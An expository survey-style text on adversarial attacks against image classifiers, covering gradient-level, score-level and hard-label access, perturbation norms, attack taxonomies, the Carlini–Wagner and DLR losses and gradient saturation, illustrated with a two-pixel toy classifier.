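# Gradient-level, score-level and hard-label adversarial attacks

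## Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. Most of the research uses images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" and adds a faint pattern that changes the label to "turtle". An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration. The model is already trained, and the attacker controls only its input.

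Some attackers want to get something such as a spam email or a malicious file past a classifier, but researchers mostly run attacks to measure how fragile a model is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that fooling a model with a small alteration proves it is at least that fragile, but failing to fool it doesn't prove it is robust, because the attack may have been weak.

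### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, is 28 by 28 pixels, so x has 784 entries. For the colour photographs that go into Inception-v3, a widely used image network, x has 268,203 entries (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *ZOO*).

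The classifier gets from x to a label in three steps. First it computes one raw number for each class. These numbers are the logits, written Z(x), and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, written F(x). It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for k classes

Fi = exp(Zi) / (exp(Z1) + exp(Z2) + … + exp(Zk)).

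The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the label can be read from either. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference for an attacker is the margin, which is the logit of the original class minus the largest of the other logits. The label changes when the margin becomes negative.

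Each step also loses information. The logits determine the probabilities, which in turn determine the label. But the probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them, and the label shows only which logit is largest.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input x' that is close to another input x but that the classifier labels differently. The difference x' − x is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x' any label other than that of x. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives x' a label the attacker chose in advance, for instance if it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific".

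A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not vice versa. How much harder depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for each of their attacks against a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. A success rate for "targeted attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these cases it covers.

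Definitions of an adversarial example differ on what makes a label "wrong". Some compare the new label with the correct one, others with the label that the classifier gave before. Under the first definition, an untargeted attack on a classifier that is right 80% of the time succeeds on the remaining 20% of inputs without changing them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use "adversarial" for any input that meets the attacker's criterion, even if the new label would make sense to a person. This matters for large perturbations, which can turn a picture into a picture of something else.

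Closeness is usually measured with a norm, which assigns a length to the perturbation. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel, however many pixels change. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white is a change of size 1 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each also has L2 size 1, but its L-infinity size is only 0.036. Two less common norms are L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and L0, the number of pixels that change. None of these norms perfectly matches what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and researchers use them largely because other researchers report their results in them.

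An experimenter can look for the smallest perturbation that works, or can fix a perturbation budget and measure how often the attack succeeds within it. The budget is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. For example, a budget of 0.05 in L-infinity lets every pixel change by up to 0.05 in either direction.

A second kind of budget limits the number of queries. An attacker who does not have a copy of the model can often still send it inputs, and a query is one input together with the answer received. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) defines a query budget as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure.

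### The input gradient

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes. The trainer chooses a loss, a single number that is high when the model's answers are bad, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. The list of these effects is the weight gradient. The trainer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times.

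An attacker can do the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and change the input. The input gradient gives how fast some output of the model, such as the loss or the margin, changes as each pixel changes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the early attacks as using the gradients from training, but taken with respect to the input instead of the parameters.

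Backpropagation computes both gradients. It runs the model forward on an input, then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how sensitive the output is to each quantity along the way. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight and can also give the gradient for the inputs, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues show in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015). An attacker needs the model's structure and weights to run the backward pass.

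Papernot and colleagues give a small example of how the input gradient helps an attacker. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons to round each input to 0 or 1 and compute the logical AND of the results. At (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which is correct because 0.37 rounds to 0. At (1, 0.43) the output should still be close to 0, but it is 0.95. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp spike in this region and is close to zero when either input is near 0. An attacker who can compute this derivative can tell where a small change to the input will greatly change the output and where it will have little effect. The spike also shows that the gradient can change a lot over a short distance, so attacks on neural networks usually recompute it after every step.

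### A classifier with two pixels

The methods in later sections are easier to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand. Take an image with two pixels, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A be 3x1 + 4x2 − 2.5 and the logit of B be 0. The margin of A over B is then

m(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 2.5.

The label is A where m is positive and B where m is negative. The points where m equals zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

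The original input is (0.5, 0.5). Its margin is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, and softmax turns the logits 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B.

Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.03, and raising x2 by 0.01 raises it by 0.04. The input gradient of the margin is therefore (3, 4), and since the model is linear, it is the same at every input. The margin has the form w1x1 + w2x2 + b, so its gradient with respect to the weights w1 and w2 is (x1, x2), which here is (0.5, 0.5). A trainer would use the weight gradient to adjust the weights 3 and 4, while an attacker uses the input gradient to adjust the two pixels.

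In L2, the gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so a step of length d lowers the margin by at most 5d, and only a step directly against the gradient lowers it that much. The margin is 1, so the attacker must move at least 1/5 = 0.2 to reach the boundary. The shortest step that does so is (−0.12, −0.16), which lands on (0.38, 0.34).

If each pixel may move by up to ε, as in an L-infinity attack, lowering both by the full ε reduces the margin the most, by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The L-infinity distance to the boundary is therefore 1/7, or about 0.143, and the attack reaches it at roughly (0.357, 0.357). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule for linear classifiers: the L2 distance is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights, and the L-infinity distance is the margin divided by their L1 norm.

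Four ways of reaching the boundary from (0.5, 0.5) compare as follows.

| Change to (x1, x2) | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.12, −0.16), straight against the gradient | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| (−0.143, −0.143), both pixels equally | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| (0, −0.25), second pixel only | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (−0.333, 0), first pixel only | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The classes tie on the boundary, so an attack has to go past it to change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Doing this in the first row gives a margin of −0.02 and the label B.

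In one respect the toy is misleading. A change of 1/7 is about 36 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and anyone would see it. Attacks on real images get by with far less, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace this to the number of pixels. In a linear model, moving every pixel by ε shifts the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with every pixel added, while ε stays the same. With 784 pixels and weights that average 3.5 in size, as they do here, a margin of 1 would be gone at ε = 1/2744, about a tenth of one brightness step. (Real margins may well grow with the number of pixels too, so the figure only illustrates the effect.)

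Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%, although people can still read the digits. The argument is exact for linear models but only a hypothesis for deep networks. Their main evidence for the hypothesis is that the same one-step method made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

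### Where the problem came from

Spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters when researchers began to study evasion, and the early theory covered only linear and similarly simple classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 2013, introduced attacks based on gradient descent. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, and five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear model. Neural networks were harder to evade, which the team attributed to a score that was nearly flat far from the boundary and so gave gradient descent no useful direction. Adding a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones helped the attack cross this flat region.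 In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of assorted photographs, such changes caused every image to be classified as "ostrich". Some examples also fooled other models. Perturbations made for one digit network, and enlarged to a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, gave a second network trained on separate digits an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

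Random noise is generally a weak attack, because the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. In another of Szegedy and colleagues' comparisons, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a digit network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for people to read but still left accuracy at 51%.

*Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks into three settings by the information the attacker can use to find that direction. In a gradient-level attack, the attacker can compute exact derivatives and, on the two-pixel classifier, would start with (3, 4). In a score-level attack, the attacker gets only the confidence scores for submitted inputs, which are 0.731 and 0.269 for the original input. In a hard-label attack, the attacker gets only the predicted class, which is A for the original input.

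## What the attacker can see in each setting

The three settings differ in what the attacker gets back for a single query x. A gradient-level attacker gets the scores F(x) plus the gradient at x of a loss that the attacker chose, a score-level attacker gets only F(x), and a hard-label attacker gets only the label. (A gradient-level attacker usually has a copy of the model and computes the answer privately, but the definition is the same.)

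In the gradient-level setting, the attacker has to see the scores as well as the gradient. On the two-pixel classifier, the gradient is the same on both sides of the boundary, so an attacker who saw only the gradient would know which way to move but not when to stop.

If the attacker lowers the second pixel from 0.5 to 0.49, the probability of A falls from 0.731 to 0.723. An attacker who sees scores can tell that the step helped. One who sees only labels can't, because the label is A both before and after the change. An attacker with gradients knows before taking the step that lowering the pixel will reduce the probability of A.

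### Names that mislead

The names "gradient-level" and "score-level" date back to at least 2021, when Garcia and colleagues used them alongside the older term "hard-label". *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept the names, equating gradient-level with "first-order" access and hard-label with seeing only the top predicted class. Most of the literature uses other terms.

| Setting | Answer for the input (0.5, 0.5) | Other names |
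|---|---|---|
| Gradient-level | gradient (3, 4), scores 0.731 and 0.269 | gradient-based, first-order, white-box |
| Score-level | scores 0.731 and 0.269 | score-based, soft-label |
| Hard-label | A | decision-based, label-only |

Researchers use some of these terms, and a few that are not in the table, in different ways. In 2017 they often called score-level attacks "oracle attacks", and Brendel and colleagues objected that the word "oracle" doesn't convey what information the attacker uses. The word is still unclear in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which uses "oracle access" for any attacker who can only observe outputs, whether these are scores or labels.

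"Black-box" is also used inconsistently. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses it to mean that the attacker sees the probabilities of all classes, and treats anything less as a further restriction. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) applies it to attackers who get either probabilities or labels. A result for "black-box attacks" could therefore belong to either the score-level or the hard-label setting.

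"White-box" is the most misleading synonym for "gradient-level", because white-box access normally includes the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of any loss, but can also inspect any layer, replace a part of the network that blocks gradients, and try as many inputs as time allows.

Some definitions of "white-box" also require knowledge of the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses two definitions in the current edition of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The first reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls an attacker with the weights but not the data "gray-box". The second, in the chapter on adversarial examples, requires only knowledge of the architecture and the weights. A typical gradient-level attacker never looks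 at the training data, and so is gray-box by the first definition and white-box by the second.

An attacker who has the weights can still lack a useful gradient. A decision tree's output, for example, is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Why seeing more can't hurt the best attacker

Each setting gives the attacker all the information available in the more restricted ones. An attacker who gets the gradient and the scores can ignore the gradient, and one who gets the scores can work out the label from them.

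The reverse is false, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) prove for labels, scores and weights in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in security research). They treat each kind of access as a machine that takes an input and returns information. One kind dominates another if an efficient procedure can turn its answers into the other's.

No procedure can recover a model's scores from its labels alone. Suppose two models agree everywhere except at one input, where their scores differ but their labels match. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell them apart. In the two-pixel classifier, scores can change at many inputs without changing any label. Doubling its weights and bias makes the margin 6x1 + 8x2 − 5, which leaves every label the same but raises the probability of A at (0.5, 0.5) from 0.731 to 0.881.

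Scores give an attacker less information than weights, although for a linear model the difference is small. Each score vector gives an equation in the unknown weights, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for them. The two-pixel classifier has three unknowns (3, 4 and −2.5), so three well-chosen queries are enough. For a nonlinear model, infinitely many sets of weights can fit any finite number of answers, so the attacker can approximate the weights but can't be certain of them.

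The best possible attacker therefore never does worse by seeing more. An attacker who sees scores can run any hard-label attack by using only the label. So against the same model, with the same perturbation budget and number of queries, the best score-level attack must succeed at least as often as the best hard-label attack. By the same argument, the best gradient-level attack must succeed at least as often as the best score-level attack. This argument requires equal numbers of queries, so it can't be used to compare an attacker with a million labels to one with ten score vectors.

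Garcia and colleagues rely on a related result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. A label depends on the model only through the scores, so it can't contain more information about the model than the scores do. Garcia and colleagues apply the inequality to hard-label attackers' gradient estimates. Under the paper's assumptions, such an estimate can't contain more information about what realistic images look like than the true gradient does.

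An attack that uses more information can still do worse than one that uses less. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran targeted attacks on a model that returned only the top label and its confidence, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Their adaptation of the Square Attack, a strong random-search method that normally uses all the scores, clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for this setting. However, SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the confidence, mostly did even better. The confidence could have helped, but nobody had found a good enough way to use it.

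Published success rates can be higher for attacks that see less of the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a common image network, without any defence. An attack that used only labels succeeded 99.4% of the time, one that used scores 98.0%, and one that used the weights 97.1%. However, their perturbations were measured in different norms (L2, L0 and L-infinity, respectively), so these figures are weak evidence of how much labels, scores or weights help an attacker.

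### How much one answer contains

For an input of d numbers and a model with K classes, a gradient has d numbers and a score vector has K. If the scores are probabilities, only K − 1 of them can vary freely because they add up to 1. A label is one of K possibilities, so it carries at most log2 K bits.

Inception-v3 has 268,203 input entries and, in the standard version, 1,000 classes. At 32 bits per number, a gradient takes up about a megabyte and a score vector about four kilobytes. A label takes up just under ten bits.

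The gradient is also more useful per number than a score vector. It gives the effect of every possible small change to the input at once, whereas a second score vector gives the effect of the one change the attacker tried. To learn the effect of each input entry from scores, the attacker would need another query for every entry.

The label gives the attacker at most ten bits, and usually much less. An untargeted attacker only needs to know whether the label has changed, which provides one bit if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and less otherwise. If the attacker is already 99% sure that the label will stay the same, the answer provides about 0.08 bits on average. Hard-label attackers therefore learn the most from inputs near the decision boundary, where they can't predict the answer.

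### Answers that fall in between

Real systems often return more than a label but less than a full score vector. Ilyas and colleagues describe two such cases, along with a third restriction that limits only the number of queries.

In what they call the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores only for the k most likely classes. Whether this amounts to score-level access depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants to know the margin. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so as long as the label hasn't changed, the margin is

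m(x) = ln(largest probability / second-largest probability).

The attacker needs only two of the 1,000 scores to compute it. Some services return confidence scores that don't add up to 1, in which case the formula may not be exact. Even with k = 1, the attacker can track the probability of the original class and try to lower it.

A targeted attacker is worse off, because the target class usually isn't among the top k at the start. Until it is, the attacker has no direct sign of progress towards it. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting with an image of the target class and gradually moving it towards the original image, keeping the target class in the top k throughout.

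The other intermediate case that Ilyas and colleagues consider is a ranked list of k labels without scores. They group it with the label-only setting. Brendel and colleagues study the special case k = 1, where the attacker sees a single label. A ranked list of five labels out of 1,000 contains up to about 50 bits, five times as much as one label. To use the ranking, Ilyas and colleagues compute a crude score by subtracting the target class's rank from k. When k = 5, a target in third place gets a 2, and one in first place gets a 4.

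A ranked list of classes helps a targeted attacker, who can see the target class move up the list. But a score based on the target's rank stays the same under most small changes to the input and then jumps, as a label does. The attacker can't estimate a gradient from it by making a tiny change and measuring the result, so the ranked list belongs with hard-label attacks.

The more coarsely a model rounds its scores, the less they reveal beyond the label. Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Lowering the second pixel by 0.01 changes the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.72, which the attacker can see. With one decimal, the rounded probability stays at 0.7, and the second pixel would have to fall by about 0.095 to change it to 0.6. With no decimals, the classifier returns only 1 or 0, which is the label. A model with rounded scores is in effect score-level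 if the attacker can take steps large enough to change the rounded value, and hard-label otherwise.

The number of classes also affects how much rounding hides. If a model with 1,000 classes rounds to two decimals, at least 800 of them show up as 0.00, because the probabilities sum to 1 and at most 200 classes can have 0.005 or more. In a targeted attack, the target class will often be among those 800 or more. Rounding can also produce ties. Probabilities of 0.504 and 0.496 both become 0.50, and the attacker can't tell which class is the label unless the model returns it separately.

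The last hard case is a service that returns gradients but keeps its weights private. An attack on it would be gradient-level but not white-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum have no category for this, because their list of what an attacker may know about a model includes weights, architecture, scores and labels, but not gradients. Gradient access would fit between weights and scores. The attacker couldn't inspect or modify the network, as someone with the weights could, and might not get to choose the loss. If the service returned only the gradient of the predicted class's score and the model had more than two classes, a targeted attacker wouldn't know which changes favour the target class.

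Even an attacker who physically possesses a model may not have access to its gradients. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker can make unlimited queries and may see every score, but can't run the backward pass without the weights.

### What the attacker already has

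Transfer attacks fall outside this scale. The attacker runs a gradient-level attack on a surrogate, another model whose weights are available, and submits the resulting example to the target, hoping the target gets it wrong too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the setting as one in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and doesn't query the target while creating the example.

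In a transfer attack, the attacker uses exact gradients from a model other than the target and gets even less information from the target than in a hard-label attack. A proper description of the attack has to cover both what the target returns and what the attacker already has, such as training data or other models.

Many papers still use a single list to classify attacks both by whether they query the model and by what the model returns. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) divides black-box attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* uses the same three types. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) classifies them more carefully, first separating transfer-based from query-based attacks and then dividing only the query-based ones by what the model returns.

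An attack that uses both queries and a surrogate is hard to place in a single list. In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker generates synthetic inputs, has the target classify them, trains a surrogate on the answers and attacks the surrogate. Calling this a transfer attack does not specify what the target returned, and accounts differ. Brendel and colleagues write that the target returned labels, while NIST describes the queries as score-based.

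A surrogate can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, even when the target returns the same information. Suya and colleagues compared attacks on a target that returned all its scores. The Square Attack alone always succeeded and needed 2,317 queries on average. They then tried examples made on four surrogates first, and ran the Square Attack only where these failed to transfer. This also always succeeded, but needed only 117 queries on average. If a score-level attack with surrogates were compared with a hard-label attack without them, much of the difference in queries would therefore be due to the surrogates rather than the scores.

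Transfer attacks can also work well without queries. The best one in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison fooled five undefended image networks 93.5% of the time on average, although these networks already misclassified about a quarter of unaltered images.

Brendel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that transfer attacks need information about the training data instead of the model, because the attacker uses it to train a surrogate. Today an attacker can often download a suitable pretrained surrogate, but someone still had to train it on similar data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum add that most of the transfer attacks they studied also assume, usually implicitly, that the attacker knows the target's training procedure.

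Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the training data critical as well, but their evidence is thin. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one transfer attack succeeded 92.6% of the time with the target's training data, and another succeeded 47.2% of the time with unrelated data. The second attack had been tested only on a custom-built model, and they call that result unreliable.

### How the taxonomies arrange this

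The two surveys and NIST all separate what the target returns from what the attacker has, at least to some extent.

| | What the target reveals | What the attacker has | Where transfer attacks go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues | label, top-k scores or all scores | amount of data, its similarity to the target's, pretrained models | attacks without interactive queries |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum | labels, scores, architecture or weights | data, training procedure, knowledge of defences | attackers who know at most the architecture but have data and the training procedure |
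| NIST | labels or scores, or full knowledge | part of a general scale from black-box to white-box | a separate heading |

Suya and colleagues make the finest distinctions among the target's answers. They sorted 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target interactively, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely this data resembles the target's. A pretrained surrogate is classified by the data it was trained on. They found no published attack for 12 of the 24 resulting combinations. They found only one attack for top-k scores, by Ilyas and colleagues, even though many commercial services return scores in this form.

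Fenaux and Kerschbaum also include white-box attacks, and they rank two attackers only when one's information dominates the other's, which is often not the case. For example, an attacker with scores but no data can't be ranked against one with labels and the target's training data, because neither can work out what the other has. The three settings can be ranked in order only if everything the attacker already has is held fixed.

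NIST's taxonomy is the coarsest. It splits black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based, with no category for top-k scores or ranked lists. None of the three taxonomies has a category defined by access to gradients. Suya and colleagues leave out white-box attacks, and the other two define their strongest attacker as one who knows the model itself. This rarely matters in practice, because nearly everyone who can compute a model's exact gradients does so from its weights.

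## The objective that gradient-level attacks minimise

An attacker who can compute gradients still has to choose a function to differentiate. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the label, so the obvious problem to solve is

minimise ‖x − x0‖ such that x and x0 have different labels,

where x0 is the original input and every pixel of x stays between 0 and 1. In a targeted attack, the label of x must be the target class instead.

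Gradient descent can't solve this directly because the label is constant on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. Suppose an attacker on the two-pixel classifier writes 1 for A and 0 for B and tries to lower that number. The gradient is (0, 0) both at the original input (0.5, 0.5) and just short of the boundary, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixels.

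### From a label to a loss

Carlini and Wagner replace the label with a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and that has a useful gradient when it hasn't. For an untargeted attack, the margin is such a function, if a tie between two classes counts as a success. The condition on the label then becomes a penalty. In the general form that Garcia and colleagues give for gradient-level attacks, the attacker solves

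minimise ‖x − x0‖ + c · L(Z(x)).

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second is a loss L, computed from the logits Z(x), that falls as the attack gets closer to success. The positive constant c sets how much extra distance to accept for a given fall in the loss. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar objective in 2013, but multiplied the distance by the constant instead of the loss.

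The two-pixel classifier shows what c does. Take the squared L2 distance as the first term and L = max(m, 0) as the loss. The margin m starts at 1, and moving a distance d straight against the gradient lowers it to 1 − 5d. Up to the boundary at d = 0.2, the objective is therefore

d² + c(1 − 5d).

The objective's derivative is 2d − 5c, which is zero at d = 2.5c. Past the boundary the loss is zero, so moving further only increases the distance.

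| c | Distance moved | Input reached | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | (0.47, 0.46) | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | (0.44, 0.42) | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0 |

For every c below 0.08 the attack stops short of the boundary, and from 0.08 on it reaches the boundary at distance 0.2. (With the plain distance instead of its square, the attack would be all or nothing. It would stay at the original input for c below 0.2 and go all the way to the boundary for c above 0.2.)

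### Finding c by binary search

For a linear classifier and squared distance, the threshold for c is twice the margin divided by the squared length of the gradient, here 2/25 = 0.08. Both quantities vary from image to image, so the attacker has to find c separately for each image.

Binary search does this by repeatedly halving a range. Starting with the range 0 to 1, the attacker tries 0.5, which succeeds. The values 0.25 and 0.125 also succeed, but 0.0625 fails because the attack stops at a distance of 0.156. The attacker then tries the value halfway between 0.0625 and 0.125. After 20 rounds, the attacker knows the threshold to within about a millionth.

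This precision is unnecessary on the toy classifier, since every c above 0.08 gives the same answer, but on neural networks too large a c makes the attack worse. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. When c is large, the first steps follow the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the distance has little effect on them. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

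### Fixing the budget instead

The other common objective limits the distance and optimises the loss:

maximise L(x) such that ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε.

The loss here has the opposite sign by convention, so it is high when the classifier is wrong. ε is the perturbation budget. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the best possible attack on the two-pixel classifier lowers the margin to 0.5 and fails. With a budget of 0.25, it lowers the margin to −0.25 and succeeds, although a change of just over 0.2 would have been enough.

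The penalised form estimates how far an image is from the boundary, while the fixed-budget form tests whether the boundary is within a given distance. Researchers usually summarise results from the first as a mean or median distance, and results from the second as robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) calls the two families "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget" and points out that these summaries can't be compared directly. The individual distances contain more information, because they give the robust accuracy at every budget. To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, the attacker has to repeat it with different values of ε.

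A fixed-budget result also does not show why an image survived the attack. The image may have started with a large margin, or it may have had a small margin that the attack could hardly lower. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these cases by recording each image's original margin and how much the attack lowered it.

The most successful way to make models robust also uses the fixed-budget form. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the attack as the inner half of a larger problem, in which the trainer looks for weights that minimise the highest loss the attacker can achieve. In practice, this means adversarial training, where the trainer attacks each training image and trains the model on the result.

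### Which loss to use

Both forms leave the loss open, and the choice matters a great deal. The obvious candidate is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For an original class y it is

CE = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where p_y is the probability of class y and the z's are the logits. An untargeted attacker tries to raise it.

With two classes, raising the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the margin, but with more classes the two objectives can favour different perturbations. Suppose that in a ten-class model one perturbation gives the original class a probability of 0.2 and each other class about 0.09. The cross-entropy is 1.61, but the label hasn't changed. Another perturbation gives the original class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, which changes the label with a cross-entropy of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first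 perturbation, even though it leaves the label unchanged.

The Carlini and Wagner loss avoids this by using the margin itself. In its untargeted form it is

L = max(m, −κ).

This loss slopes down and then stays flat, a shape called a hinge. The parameter κ sets where the flat part begins, and so how far past the boundary the attack goes. With κ = 0, the attack aims for the boundary. With κ = 0.1, the attack on the two-pixel classifier continues to a margin of −0.1, at a distance of 0.22, and needs a c of at least 0.088. A margin of −κ means that the new class is exp(κ) times as probable as the original one, or about ten times as probable when κ is 2.3. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they want the smallest perturbation, and raise it when they want an example more likely to fool other models too.

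"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses on MNIST, searching separately for the weight c on each loss. Against random targets, cross-entropy and the hinge on logits both always succeeded, but the average L2 distance was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the hinge. The same hinge computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

The hinge has a weakness of its own, because its size depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divide by another difference of logits to remove this dependence. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, is

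DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is unchanged and is positive once the attack succeeds. It requires at least three classes, so suppose the two-pixel classifier has a third class with a logit of −1. The logits at the original input are then 1, 0 and −1. Multiplying all the logits by 20 leaves every predicted label unchanged but affects the losses very differently.

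| Loss, as a quantity to maximise | Logits 1, 0, −1 | Logits 20, 0, −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.000000002 |
| Carlini and Wagner (minus the margin) | −1 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

### When the gradient rounds to zero

The tiny cross-entropy in the table comes with a tiny gradient. In terms of the input,

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over all other classes i.

When p_y is close to 1, both 1 − p_y and every other probability are close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish, which is called saturation.

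In the two-class version of the toy, the logit of B is constant, so only the first term is left. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is −0.269 × (3, 4), which is shorter than the margin's gradient but lies along the same line, so it is just as useful. Multiplying the logits by 20 raises the probability of A to about 0.999999998. The largest number below 1 in the usual 32-bit format is about 0.99999994, so the computer rounds the probability to 1. Then 1 − p_A is exactly 0, and the attacker gets a gradient of (0, 0), the same as from the label. On this classifier, this happens whenever the margin is above about 17.

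Carlini and Wagner found the problem in networks trained with defensive distillation, which incidentally made the logits about a hundred times larger. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a defended CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Before the division, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits left the network's labels unchanged, but the same attack then gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

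Rounding can spoil a gradient before it reaches zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound on the relative error. For an attack that hasn't succeeded yet, the useful part of the gradient is

(1 − p_1)∇(z_2 − z_1),

where 1 and 2 are the classes with the largest and second-largest logits. The rounding error has a fixed maximum, so the smaller 1 − p_1 is, the larger the error can be in proportion. On the toy with a margin of 15, 1 − p_A is about 0.0000003, and rounding alone can change it by a tenth. With two classes this affects only the gradient's length. With more classes it can also change the direction, because the errors in the different terms don't match.

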